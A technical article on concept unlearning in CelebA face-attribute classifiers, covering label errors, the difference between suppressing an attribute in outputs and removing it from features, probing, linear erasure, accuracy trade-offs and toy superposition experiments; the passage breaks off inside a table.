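# Concept unlearning in CelebA classifiers: removing a face attribute from the output and from the internal features

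## CelebA classifiers and three meanings of removing an attribute

A face attribute classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is smiling, bald or wearing eyeglasses. Much of the research on these classifiers uses CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Concept unlearning means changing a network so that it no longer encodes one of these attributes, or no longer relies on it, but still works for the others.

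If a developer deletes the Male output from a network that reports all 40 CelebA attributes, the network reports the other 39. The deletion changes only the last step of the computation, so the earlier steps still extract the same features from each photograph. Those features still include whatever distinguished the faces labeled Male, and anyone with access to them could try to train a new Male output on them.

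### The dataset and its labels

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA. According to MMLAB's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 attributes marked present or absent in each image. TensorFlow's catalogue lists the official split as 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test images. Liu and colleagues divided the images by person, so a network cannot score well on the test set by memorising people's faces during training.

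CelebA's labels contain many errors. A professional labelling company supplied them, and the original paper does not describe its method. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. The two agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They differed on 3 images for Eyeglasses and 23 for Male, but on 512 for High Cheekbones, which is no better than coin-tossing. Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's labels for those 12 attributes. By the checkers' consensus, the labels were wrong for 43% of the images marked Bald and 0.4% of those marked not Bald. For Male, the figures were 4.2% and 0.2%. *MAAD-Face* (2020) puts the overall accuracy of CelebA's annotations at 85%, and *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least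 a third of the images have one or more wrong labels.

Some labels also depend on the gender the annotator saw. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, noticed that people labelled Young and Male look much older than people labelled Young but not Male. They also classed Attractive, Pointy Nose, Receding Hairline and both eyebrow attributes as gender-dependent. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) predicted the Attractive label from the other labels, with separate models for female-perceived and male-perceived faces. Smiling, Wearing Lipstick and Oval Face generally counted towards Attractive in the female-perceived model and against it in the male-perceived one. A researcher who removes Male usually checks a set of control attributes that the edit should leave intact. If Young or Attractive is among them, its accuracy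 may fall even if the edit removes only Male, because the label itself depends partly on Male.

(The audits do not agree on everything. Ramaswamy and colleagues class High Cheekbones and Narrow Eyes as reasonably consistent, while Wu's two annotators disagreed on 512 and 394 images out of 1,000.)

Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that CelebA's documentation does not say whether the Male label means sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. Since the labellers had only photographs, the label is best read as perceived gender, which the dataset forces into two values. A network that "encodes Male" therefore encodes whatever led annotators to apply the label.

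### Encoder, features and head

A classifier of this kind has an encoder, which turns an image x into a vector of numbers z = f(x), called the features, and a head, which turns the features into a prediction for each attribute. In the simplest head, each attribute k has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k, and the network predicts that the attribute is present when w_k · z + b_k is above zero. Deleting the Male output removes one weight vector and one offset but leaves the features z unchanged for every image.

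Researchers partly choose where the encoder ends and the head begins. Ramaswamy and colleagues put a two-layer head on a ResNet-50, a standard image network. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) splits its networks at a middle layer, so its "classifier" includes much of what other researchers would call the encoder. A finding about features therefore applies to one particular layer.

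In one of the two main set-ups used in work on CelebA, a single network has 40 outputs, one per attribute. *MOON* (2016) is the standard early example. Its loss adds up the squared errors over all the attributes, so training directly rewards features that encode the Male attribute. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) compared MOON with 40 separate networks, one per attribute, and found almost the same mean error, 9.06% for the shared network and 9.20% for the separate ones. But sharing a network does link the attributes. When they added a tiny perturbation to a photograph so that the shared network stopped detecting Wearing Lipstick, its outputs for Attractive and Heavy Makeup also flipped.

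The other set-up has one target, often Smiling, and treats Male as an unwanted attribute. The classifier has no Male output to delete, so the remaining questions are whether its Smiling prediction depends on Male and whether its internal features encode Male.

A variant of the single-target design freezes the encoder and trains only a small head. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, general-purpose encoders pretrained on large image collections. Results from this variant reflect how general-purpose encoders represent CelebA images, so they may not apply to a network whose encoder was trained on CelebA.

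### Reported, used, decodable

An attribute is *reported* if someone can read it from the model's outputs. It is *used* if changing its trace in the features changes the outputs. It is *decodable* if a new predictor, trained on the features, recovers it better than chance. In the cases relevant here, an attribute can have one of these properties without another. *Output suppression* is a change that stops the attribute from being reported, whatever the features still contain. *Representation removal* is a change after which a stated class of predictors can no longer recover the attribute from the features.

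A classifier's output can reveal an attribute that the classifier doesn't use. If a network's only output is Mustache, a "yes" almost certainly reveals Male as well, because 99.96% of the training images with the Mustache label also have the Male label, by Zaigrajew and colleagues' count. Yet the network may get its answer from the upper lip alone, in which case altering every other sign of Male in the features would not change the answer. The developer who deleted the Male output has the same problem, because some of the 39 remaining outputs still reveal Male.

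A classifier can use an attribute that a given kind of predictor cannot recover from its features. Suppose two features, u and v, each take the value +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and a face has the Male label exactly when u and v are equal. A Smiling head with a hidden layer can compare the two, and its answer may depend on whether they match. But a linear predictor of Male trained to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes, can do no better than give every face a probability of one half, because u and v each average zero in both groups. A predictor that can multiply u by v recovers Male perfectly. Whether an attribute is "decodable" therefore depends on the class of predictors. It also depends on how success is measured, since a linear threshold that isolates one of the four combinations of u and v would classify three quarters of the faces correctly.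 Linear erasure edits the features so that no linear predictor gains anything from them as measured by such a loss, and its guarantee is limited to those predictors and that kind of measure.

An attribute can be decodable from a network's features even when the network doesn't report it, as after the deletion of the Male output. This can happen even in a network that was never trained on Male labels. Liu and colleagues first trained their attribute network to tell about eight thousand people apart, without attribute labels, and then sorted face images by how strongly each unit responded. For some units, the sorted faces changed gradually from one gender to the other, and for others the order tracked race. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) uses the term overlearning for the learning of features that reveal attributes the task did not call for. It conjectures that complicated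 training data push a network towards features more general than the task needs. Identity training is a common starting point in practice. The smiling detector documented in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) began as a face recognition network and was then fine-tuned on smiles, so its encoder may well have separated faces by gender before it was trained on any Smiling labels.

People who audit classifiers worry about a classifier that uses an attribute without reporting it. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) used generated faces to test a Smiling classifier trained on CelebA, altering one CelebA attribute at a time. In some pairs, the classifier's answer changed even though the mouths looked nearly identical, most readily for faces it already classified with low confidence. This is good evidence that the classifier depends on something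 other than the smile, but because the test changed only the image, it does not show where the features encode the attribute. Finding that requires editing the features themselves, for instance along a concept activation vector, a direction in feature space that separates examples with a concept from examples without it.

### Probes, and what a guess would score

Researchers usually measure decodability with a probe, a separate predictor trained to recover the attribute from a frozen encoder's features. The probe may be linear or a small neural network, and its score on images it wasn't trained on shows how much of the attribute that kind of predictor can recover. Liu and colleagues built the original CelebA classifier in nearly the same way, training a linear predictor for each attribute on features from an already trained encoder.

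A probe's accuracy can't be interpreted by itself, because a predictor that ignores the image can also be right most of the time. Rozsa and colleagues found that always guessing the more common answer for each attribute has a mean error of only 19.96% across CelebA. If a share p of the test images has the attribute, the accuracy of this guess is the larger of p and 1 − p, and leakage is the probe's accuracy minus the guess's accuracy. The table compares the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' classifier on each attribute with that of the guess, calculated from Zaigrajew and colleagues' attribute counts.

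| Attribute | Share of test images | Commoner answer scores | Liu and colleagues' accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 38.7% | 61.3% | 98% | about 37 |
| Smiling | 50.0% | 50.0% | 92% | about 42 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 93.5% | 99% | 5 to 6 |
| Narrow Eyes | 14.9% | 85.1% | 81% | about −4 |
| Bald | 2.1% | 97.9% | 98% | about 0 |

An accuracy of 98% on Male is close to the best anyone could expect, because nearly 2% of the Male labels are probably wrong. On Bald, a program would get 98% by labeling every photograph "not bald".

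The meaning of an unlearning result can depend on the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Guo and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles while removing Male from its features, then simulated an attacker who trained a decoder to recover Male. On their smallest network, the decoder's accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.51, but they don't report the majority rate. If the test images were split evenly between the two labels, the decoder's advantage over guessing fell from 14 points to about 1. If the images followed the proportions of CelebA's test set, the decoder beat guessing by less than 3 points before unlearning and did worse than guessing afterwards. That would suggest a poorly fitted decoder more than features that no longer contain Male.

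Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative images, gives a constant answer only 50%, but it can be high even when most of a model's positive answers are wrong. In *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, Lingenfelter and Hand raised a model's balanced accuracy to 88.4%, only slightly behind the best published systems, while its average precision was 58.6%. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. For Bald, the test set has 423 bald faces and 19,539 others. A probe that is right on 90% of each group has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it flags about 381 bald faces and about 1,950 others, so about five in six of its positive answers are wrong. Lingenfelter and Hand recommend F1, which combines precision with the share of positives found and gives no credit for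 the many easy negatives. For unlearning, the choice of metric depends on what one wants to learn. A balanced accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the features carry some information about Bald, but not that an attacker could pick out the bald people.

### Forgetting an attribute, an example or a class

Most work on machine unlearning concerns training examples. For example, when a person withdraws consent, the developer must undo the influence of that person's photographs on the model. Class unlearning removes a whole category, such as one of the ten kinds of object in a small image dataset. Both have a clear standard of success, the retrained reference, which is a new model trained from scratch without the deleted data. Retraining for every request is impractical, so faster methods are judged by how closely their results match this reference.

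Attribute unlearning has no such ready standard. Guo and colleagues, who describe their work as the first on unlearning at the attribute level, write the goal as an equation in which the unlearned model's feature representations have the same distribution as those of a model that learned without the attribute. That second model is hard to produce. Visual cues for Male are spread across the hair, skin, jaw and clothing in every image, and dropping all the images labelled Male would leave a dataset of women's faces, not one without gender. Guo and colleagues tried cutting out the image regions to which a Male classifier paid most attention and retraining on what was left. Accuracy on Smiling fell from 0.79 to 0.50, about chance, because the cuts also removed facial information needed to recognize a smile.

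One could instead keep the images, withhold only the Male labels, and train a network on the other 39 attributes. This is easy to do, and the resulting network may be the right reference for a developer who only has to show that the Male labels had no influence. But Liu and colleagues found gender-sensitive units in a network trained on identity without any attribute labels, so Male could well remain decodable from the features of a network retrained this way. An edited network that matches it would then pass the unlearning test but fail the test for representation removal.

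How much this matters depends on why someone wants the attribute removed. Guo and colleagues are motivated by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, and by the risk that an attacker obtains the features. Deleting an output does nothing to stop that attacker. The attribute has to be unrecoverable from the features, even with the strongest probe the attacker could train.

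Fairness research mainly evaluates a classifier's outputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues measure, among other things, the gap between the false negative rates for faces with and without the Male label. A Smiling classifier that misses the same fraction of smiles in both groups does well on this measure, even if a probe can predict Male perfectly from its features.

Someone debugging a classifier cares about whether it uses the attribute. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the example of a hat detector that relies on glasses because people often wear hats and sunglasses together outdoors. As a result, it misses hats on people without glasses. The repair has to break that dependence and otherwise leave the detector unchanged. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure what they call collateral damage, the change in a classifier's performance on images that never had the unwanted attribute. This repair doesn't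 require removing every trace of glasses from the features, and doing so could reduce accuracy on anything else that depends on them.

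## Theory: how features can keep what the output has lost

The head of a classifier computes every output from the features, so the outputs can't contain anything about a photograph that the features lack. Removing an attribute from the features therefore removes it from the outputs. But a developer can remove an attribute from the outputs without changing the features.

### From features to outputs

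Let A be 1 for a face with the attribute and 0 for a face without it, and let z be the face's features. Suppose z is independent of A, meaning that the features have the same distribution in both groups. A yes-or-no output is "yes" for some set of feature vectors, and features from the two groups fall into that set equally often, so the output gives no information about A. The same holds for numerical scores, any number of outputs taken together, and any head that someone trains on z later. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from features, relies on this inequality to argue that a model cannot use a concept if its internal features hold no information about it.

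A weaker form holds when the features are only nearly independent of A. If an output is "yes" for 30% of one group and 20% of the other, it predicts A with a balanced accuracy of 55%. So if the best possible predictor of A from z has a balanced accuracy of 52%, no output can have "yes" rates that differ by more than 4 points. This limit depends on the best possible predictor, and a trained probe may be less accurate than that. The argument also assumes that the head receives only z. If a developer edits one branch of a network while another branch still carries the attribute to the head, the guarantee no longer holds.

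### A classifier with two features

Suppose an encoder reduces each photograph to two numbers, s and g. The first, s, is +1 for a smiling face and −1 otherwise, and the second, g, is +1 for a face with glasses and −1 otherwise. The head has the weight vector (1, 0) for Smiling and (0, 1) for Eyeglasses, with no offsets, so the Smiling output equals s and the Eyeglasses output equals g.

Deleting the Eyeglasses output removes the weight vector (0, 1) from the head. The encoder still maps each photograph to the same pair (s, g), so anyone who puts (0, 1) back recovers every old Eyeglasses answer. If people with glasses smile as often as people without them, the remaining Smiling output gives no information about glasses. Even a perfect test of the outputs therefore can't rule out that the features still hold all the information about glasses.

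A developer could also keep the Eyeglasses output but set its weights to zero and its offset below zero, so that the network always predicts "no glasses". This prediction is correct for 93.5% of images in CelebA's test set, so the change would lower the output's accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points.

### What the lipstick output reveals about Male

Smiles and glasses were unrelated in the example, but in CelebA other outputs still reveal Male after a developer deletes the Male output. One is Wearing Lipstick, which has a strong negative correlation with Male because the two labels rarely occur together. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) puts the strength of this correlation at about 0.80 in the training images, and *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* gives −0.789 for all 202,599 images.

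Turning this correlation into an accuracy requires the base rates. The counts that *SwordBench* gives for the three splits add up to 84,434 images with the Male label (41.7%) and 95,715 with Wearing Lipstick (47.2%). For two yes-or-no labels M and L, the correlation is

r = [P(M and L) − P(M)P(L)] / √[P(M)(1 − P(M)) P(L)(1 − P(L))].

Putting in −0.789 and solving for P(M and L) gives 0.27%, or roughly 550 images with both labels. The other counts follow by subtraction.

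| | Wearing Lipstick | No lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Male | about 550 | about 83,900 |
| Not Male | about 95,200 | about 23,000 |

Guessing "male" whenever lipstick is absent and "not male" otherwise is right on about 179,100 images, or 88.4%. Using the rounded correlation of −0.80 gives 88.9%. Always guessing "not male" would be right on 58.3%, so the lipstick label alone adds about 30 points. A correlation of −0.80 is the strongest negative correlation these base rates permit, since it would mean that no image had both labels.

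The rule makes nearly all its mistakes on women without lipstick. Its guess of "not male" when lipstick is present is right more than 99% of the time, but its guess of "male" when lipstick is absent is right only 78% of the time. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), which uses a face dataset with the same attribute labels, lists 99% of lipstick-wearers as women. Other outputs can correct some of the rule's mistakes, since women also make up 96% of the people with earrings and 94% of those with blond hair in that dataset.

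These figures use CelebA's labels, but an outsider would see a network's outputs, which sometimes differ from the labels. Each difference changes the guess for one image, so if the lipstick output were wrong on 5% of images, the guess would still be right on at least 83%. Deleting the lipstick output as well would only partly prevent such guessing, because Heavy Makeup is also correlated with Male (−0.667).

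### Equal means and linear erasure

Full independence is hard to check or impose because it concerns the whole distribution of the features. Linear erasure only requires the average feature vector to be the same in both groups. *LEACE* proves that linear predictors do no better with the features than without them exactly when this condition holds.

Let μ1 be the average of z over faces with the attribute and μ0 the average over faces without it. A linear predictor gives each face a score b + w · z, and a loss function sets a penalty for each score, given the true label. The loss is convex if the penalty for an average of several scores is never higher than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the number of mistakes is not. The theorem is that the following two statements are equivalent, provided that both groups contain some faces and the features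 have finite averages:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant score.
- μ1 = μ0.

Suppose first that the means are equal. For any linear predictor, replacing each face's score with the average score of its group cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. The two group averages, b + w · μ1 and b + w · μ0, are equal, so some constant score does at least as well as the linear predictor.

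Now suppose the means differ and the loss is cross-entropy. The best constant predictor gives every face the probability p, the share of faces that have the attribute. Adding a very small weight vector w to this predictor changes the expected loss by approximately −p(1 − p)(μ1 − μ0) · w. A small w along μ1 − μ0 makes this change negative, so a linear predictor beats the best constant.

For a yes-or-no attribute such as Male, a linear edit can therefore meet the condition by removing a single direction, μ1 − μ0, from the feature space. Much research on erasure algorithms concerns how to do this with little other damage.

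*LEACE* also shows that two groups have equal feature means exactly when every linear score has the same average in both groups. But a linear head outputs "yes" when its score passes a threshold, so two groups with the same average score can still get "yes" at very different rates.

### Equal means, unequal spread

Suppose the features consist of a single number z, and half of the faces have the attribute. In both groups z is normally distributed with mean 0, but its variance is 1 for faces without the attribute and 9 for faces with it. Because the means are equal, logistic regression, which fits a linear score by minimising cross-entropy, can do no better than predict a probability of one half for every face.

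A single threshold does better, with an accuracy of up to 62.1%. The rule "attribute present if z > t" is right with probability ½[1 + Φ(t) − Φ(t/3)], where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The best threshold is t = (3/2)√(ln 3) ≈ 1.57, where the two bell curves cross. At this threshold, the rule classifies the attribute as present in 30.0% of the faces that have it and 5.8% of those that don't.

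This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy counts mistakes and is not a convex loss. The threshold finds the faces with the attribute on the far right but misses those on the far left. A linear score that rises with z gives a face at z = −5 a very low probability of having the attribute, although nearly every face that far out has it. The cross-entropy penalty for these confident mistakes outweighs the gains on the right.

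The rule "attribute present if z² > 2.47" detects the attribute at both high and low values of z. Its accuracy is 74.2%, and its gain over guessing is twice that of the threshold rule. No rule can do better here, because the attribute is more likely present than absent exactly when z² > 2.47.

The same problem can arise in the simplest CelebA head. Suppose a developer has perfectly erased Male in the linear sense, but the feature direction behind the Smiling output still has a wider spread for men. If the output's offset is badly placed, the head could label 30% of one group as smiling and 6% of the other, even though a logistic regression probe could not detect Male in the features.

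The theorem also suggests why a nonlinear probe can succeed. The average of z² is 1 in one group and 9 in the other, so adding z² as a second feature makes the group means unequal, and a linear predictor can use that difference. A head or probe with a hidden layer can compute a similar feature. The features are fully independent of the attribute only if every such function of them has the same average in both groups.

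*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) warns that a nonlinear adversary can recover a concept after linear erasure. *LEACE* notes that erasing a concept against a class of predictors prevents a model from using it only if that class is expressive enough relative to the model. It also raises an extreme case in which the features encode an attribute cryptographically, so that the attribute is present but no practical predictor could extract it under standard assumptions about computation.

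### The cost of removing a correlated attribute

Deleting the Male output does not affect the classifier's accuracy on Wearing Lipstick, but making the features independent of Male greatly reduces it, whatever method the developer uses.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any output that is "yes" equally often in two groups. As shown above, this includes every yes-or-no output computed from features that are independent of the group. Let p1 and p0 be the shares of the two groups that have the target label, and let r be the share of "yes" outputs in each group. In the first group, a share p1 of the faces has the label but a share r gets a "yes", so the output must be wrong on a share of at least |p1 − r|. In the second group, it must be wrong on at least |p0 − r|. The two error rates therefore add up to at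 least |p1 − r| + |p0 − r|, which can't be smaller than |p1 − p0|.

From the counts above, about 0.6% of the Male images and 80.5% of the other images have the lipstick label. If the output is "lipstick" equally often in both groups, their error rates must add up to at least about 80 points, so at least one group has an error rate of about 40% or more. Overall accuracy is highest when the output matches the labels of the larger group, women. It could then be correct for every woman, but would have to be "lipstick" for about four in five men. Overall accuracy would be at most 67%, compared with 53% for always answering "no lipstick".

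The bound is much lower for Smiling. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*. If that holds across CelebA and half of all the faces smile, about 56% of women and 42% of men smile. The error rates for the two groups must then add up to at least about 14 points.

Information theory gives another way to measure the same loss. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats features as having finitely many values, with no value shared between groups. In this setting, after an edit perfectly erases A, the features can retain at most H(z|A) bits of information, the entropy of the original features once A is known. The Male label has 0.98 bits of entropy, so this bound is only about one bit below the entropy of the original features. An actual edit may lose more, since the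 bound is not always attainable.

Removing one bit from the features could preserve nearly all their information and still severely degrade the prediction of a particular label. The lipstick label has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, and only 0.44 bits remain once Male is known. Features independent of Male can therefore carry at most 0.44 bits about lipstick.

Linear erasure also limits how well a linear head can predict attributes correlated with Male. After erasure, every linear score has zero correlation with Male, so if Male and lipstick have a correlation of −0.789, a linear score can account for at most 1 − 0.789², or 38%, of the variance in the lipstick label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions once the developer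 refits a linear head, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and the fit does not penalize large weights. The choice of projection can matter when the developer keeps the old head or refits it with such a penalty.

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates trade-offs of this kind on CelebA. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), the study took High Cheekbones as the target and gender and age as the sensitive attributes. It used the estimates to evaluate more than 900 supervised image models and more than 100 zero-shot models, which had no training on the task. High Cheekbones is a poor choice of target because the two annotators in Wu and colleagues' audit agreed on it no more often than chance. The estimates therefore describe a trade-off with a very noisy label, and may be a poor guide to the trade-off for an attribute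 that people can identify reliably.

A lipstick detector can look at the lips without using gender, but its output would still reveal information about Male, as a mustache detector's does. Requiring independence from Male makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. A developer can avoid this loss if the goal is only to stop the classifier from using other signs of Male, but not if the goal is to hide Male from anyone who has the features.

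### Identical outputs that one training step separates

The earlier classifier has features (s, g), and a second classifier has features (s, 0). Both have a single Smiling output with the weight vector (1, 0), so they give the same score for every photograph, but only the first classifier's features encode glasses.

We now train each head for one step on a photograph of a smiling person with glasses, correctly labelled Smiling. With cross-entropy loss and a step size of 1, gradient descent adds 0.27 times the photograph's features to the weights. The first head's weights become (1.27, 0.27) and the second's become (1.27, 0).

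| Face | Score before, both classifiers | After, features (s, g) | After, features (s, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, glasses | 1 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Smiling, no glasses | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Not smiling, glasses | −1 | −1.00 | −1.27 |
| Not smiling, no glasses | −1 | −1.54 | −1.27 |

The first classifier's Smiling score now depends on glasses, although nobody gave it a glasses label. Before the step, the attribute was decodable but the classifier didn't use it.

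Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a general version of this result. They compare an unlearned model with a retrained reference, where both have linear heads without offsets and give identical outputs on a fixed set of N images. Each head is updated by one step of gradient descent on the same labelled image i, while the encoders stay frozen. The loss must have a nonzero gradient at every image, so that each step changes the head.

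The step moves the output for image j by an amount proportional to z_i · z_j, the dot product of the two images' features. If the two models have different dot products for images i and j, their outputs for image j separate. To measure the total disagreement, Dolgova and colleagues carry out the step separately for each of the N images and square the differences between the models' outputs. They then divide by the squared step size and gradient, and add up the results. The sum equals exactly

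Σ over all i and j of (z_i · z_j − z′_i · z′_j)²,

where z and z′ are the two models' features. Agreement survives every possible step only if the two models have the same dot product for every pair of images. They need not have the same features, since rotating the whole feature space leaves all the dot products unchanged.

Dividing by the step size and gradient simplifies the formula but can hide how small the effect is. When both models already classify an image with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero and one step barely changes either head. The gradient is much larger for examples the models get wrong, such as forgotten images with their original labels. Dolgova and colleagues therefore consider the result especially relevant to attempts to reteach a model what it has forgotten.

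They also prove that matching a retrained model may require new features. In their constructed dataset, an easy shortcut predicts the label everywhere. A second signal, the product of two inputs, correlates with the label in one direction in most of the data and in the opposite direction in a small remainder. The inputs are scaled so that the two parts cancel, and a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. If the remainder is deleted, however small it is, a retrained network relies on the product. Erasing features from the first network cannot produce the retrained one, because the first network never learned the product.

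Their main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small image network, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They removed 20 classes and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining, using 20 trained models for each. To compare features, they looked for the main patterns in how each set of models responds across images. Their discrepancy score measures how much of the retrained models' pattern is missing from the unlearned models. They then froze each encoder and trained a new head on Flowers-102, a flower classification task. The table gives the results for four of the eight methods.

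| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Missing features, on flower images | Flowers-102 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random Labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |

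Representation Unlearning matched retraining best on the usual accuracy measures, but its features on the forgotten images differed most from those of the retrained model. It also had one of the largest accuracy gaps from retraining when Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on the retained images plus half of the forgotten ones. Influence Unlearning had forgotten nothing, and its features transferred almost perfectly to flowers. When the new heads were trained only on retained images, all eight methods, including Influence Unlearning, scored essentially zero on the forgotten classes, because a head trained without examples of a class can't learn to predict it, whatever the features contain.

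The experiment supports the idea more than it tests the theorem. The theorem concerns a single step from identical outputs, whereas these heads trained for 30 epochs and the models' accuracies already differed. Several methods that transferred badly to flowers had also lost 5 or 6 points of ordinary test accuracy, so general damage to the network could explain part of the pattern. Dolgova and colleagues addressed this by editing the features directly. For SalUn, another of the eight methods, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second task with pet photographs, while adding random ones did not. In the test with half of the forgotten images, a control that removed the same unmatched features but added random ones also helped, though less.

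The experiment tested forgotten classes in CIFAR-100 rather than attributes in CelebA, but the theorem does not depend on the kind of image, so it also applies to a CelebA classifier with a linear head without offsets. If such a classifier's features encode Male and a reference model's do not, so that the dot products of their features differ, the two models may give identical answers now but disagree after someone fine-tunes their heads.

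## Small models in which every feature is known

The theory shows that an attribute can survive in the features after it disappears from the outputs, but not whether ordinary training leaves a network in that state. This is hard to check in a network trained on CelebA, because a probe that fails to recover Male may be too weak. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers who study a trained network have to estimate both the features' values and their directions. In a small model with artificial inputs, the experimenter chooses the attributes and can calculate exactly what each one adds to the internal state. The main experiments below use such models, with lists of numbers as inputs instead of photographs.

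### Two attributes on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input x is a list of 16 numbers, one per attribute. Each attribute is present with probability 10%, independently of the others. Its number is a strength between 0.2 and 1 if it is present, and zero if it is absent. The encoder compresses the list into four hidden numbers, h = Ex, and the decoder reconstructs each of the 16 numbers as ReLU(u · h + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

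With only four hidden numbers for 16 attributes, some attributes have to share directions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this when features are sparse (usually absent). They trained networks to store five features in two hidden numbers. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

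An opposite pair, A and B, can share one hidden number because of the ReLU. Suppose the number equals B's strength minus A's. If only B is present, at strength 0.5, the number is 0.5, so B's output is ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 and A's is ReLU(−0.5) = 0. If only A is present at that strength, the outputs swap. The scheme fails when both are present, but in Samanta and colleagues' inputs this happens 1% of the time, while exactly one is present 18% of the time.

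Samanta and colleagues imposed this arrangement on two attributes, A and B, and trained the decoder to reconstruct all 16. They then trained the decoder further with a penalty on B's output, keeping the encoder frozen. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the output detects B. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without B, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and an output that is always zero scores 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC can't be raised by always guessing the more common answer.

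The table gives averages over 30 models. The error on A is the mean squared difference between A's output and its true strength.

| Change to the model | AUROC for B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Erase B's direction from the hidden numbers | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Apply LEACE, a linear erasure method, to B | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |
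| Train B's output towards zero, then restore its bias | 0.820 | 0.0203 |

Erasing B's direction removes B completely from this model. The other attributes are independent of B, so no probe could find anything about B in the hidden numbers afterward. But A lies on the same axis, so it is erased too. A's output then has a higher error than the roughly 0.041 it would have if it were always zero, because it still responds to interference from the other attributes.

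If the directions of A and B are not exactly opposite, a skewed linear map can remove B and leave A intact. Samanta and colleagues prove that such a map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The factor is 2.3 at ρ = −0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = −0.99, and at ρ = −1 no such map exists. There is evidence of a similar problem in larger networks. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning biology did less damage to other knowledge in the models that separated the two more.

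Training B's output towards zero doesn't affect A, but it only hides B. B's presence still raises the score u · h + b, but the score is now so low that the ReLU nearly always turns it into zero. Restoring only the old bias b, a single number, raises the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820. Restoring only the old weights u raises it to 0.557, and restoring both recovers the original detector exactly.

The recovery is useful but partial. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the restored output detects 37% of the inputs with B and wrongly flags 1.2% of the others. No decoder could recover B perfectly from these hidden numbers, because A alone at strength 0.3 makes the same contribution to them as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3.

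Because the encoder was frozen, B was certain to survive in the hidden numbers. The informative result is that Samanta and colleagues could bring B back just by restoring a bias saved before the suppression. An outsider may not have that bias, but someone with labelled examples of B could try different values. Restoring the bias worked less well in other designs. In models that had learned their own encoders, suppression lowered the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.540, and the old bias raised it only to 0.658. In models with an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, the old bias raised it only from 0.509 to 0.538, because the suppression had changed that layer as well.

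### An output can grow without detecting anything

Samanta and colleagues also tried to revive B by replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns a strongly negative score into a large output. Suppose that after suppression B's score is B's strength minus A's strength minus 1, and that the old bias was zero.

| Input | Score | ReLU | Absolute value | ReLU with old bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
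| Only B, at 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
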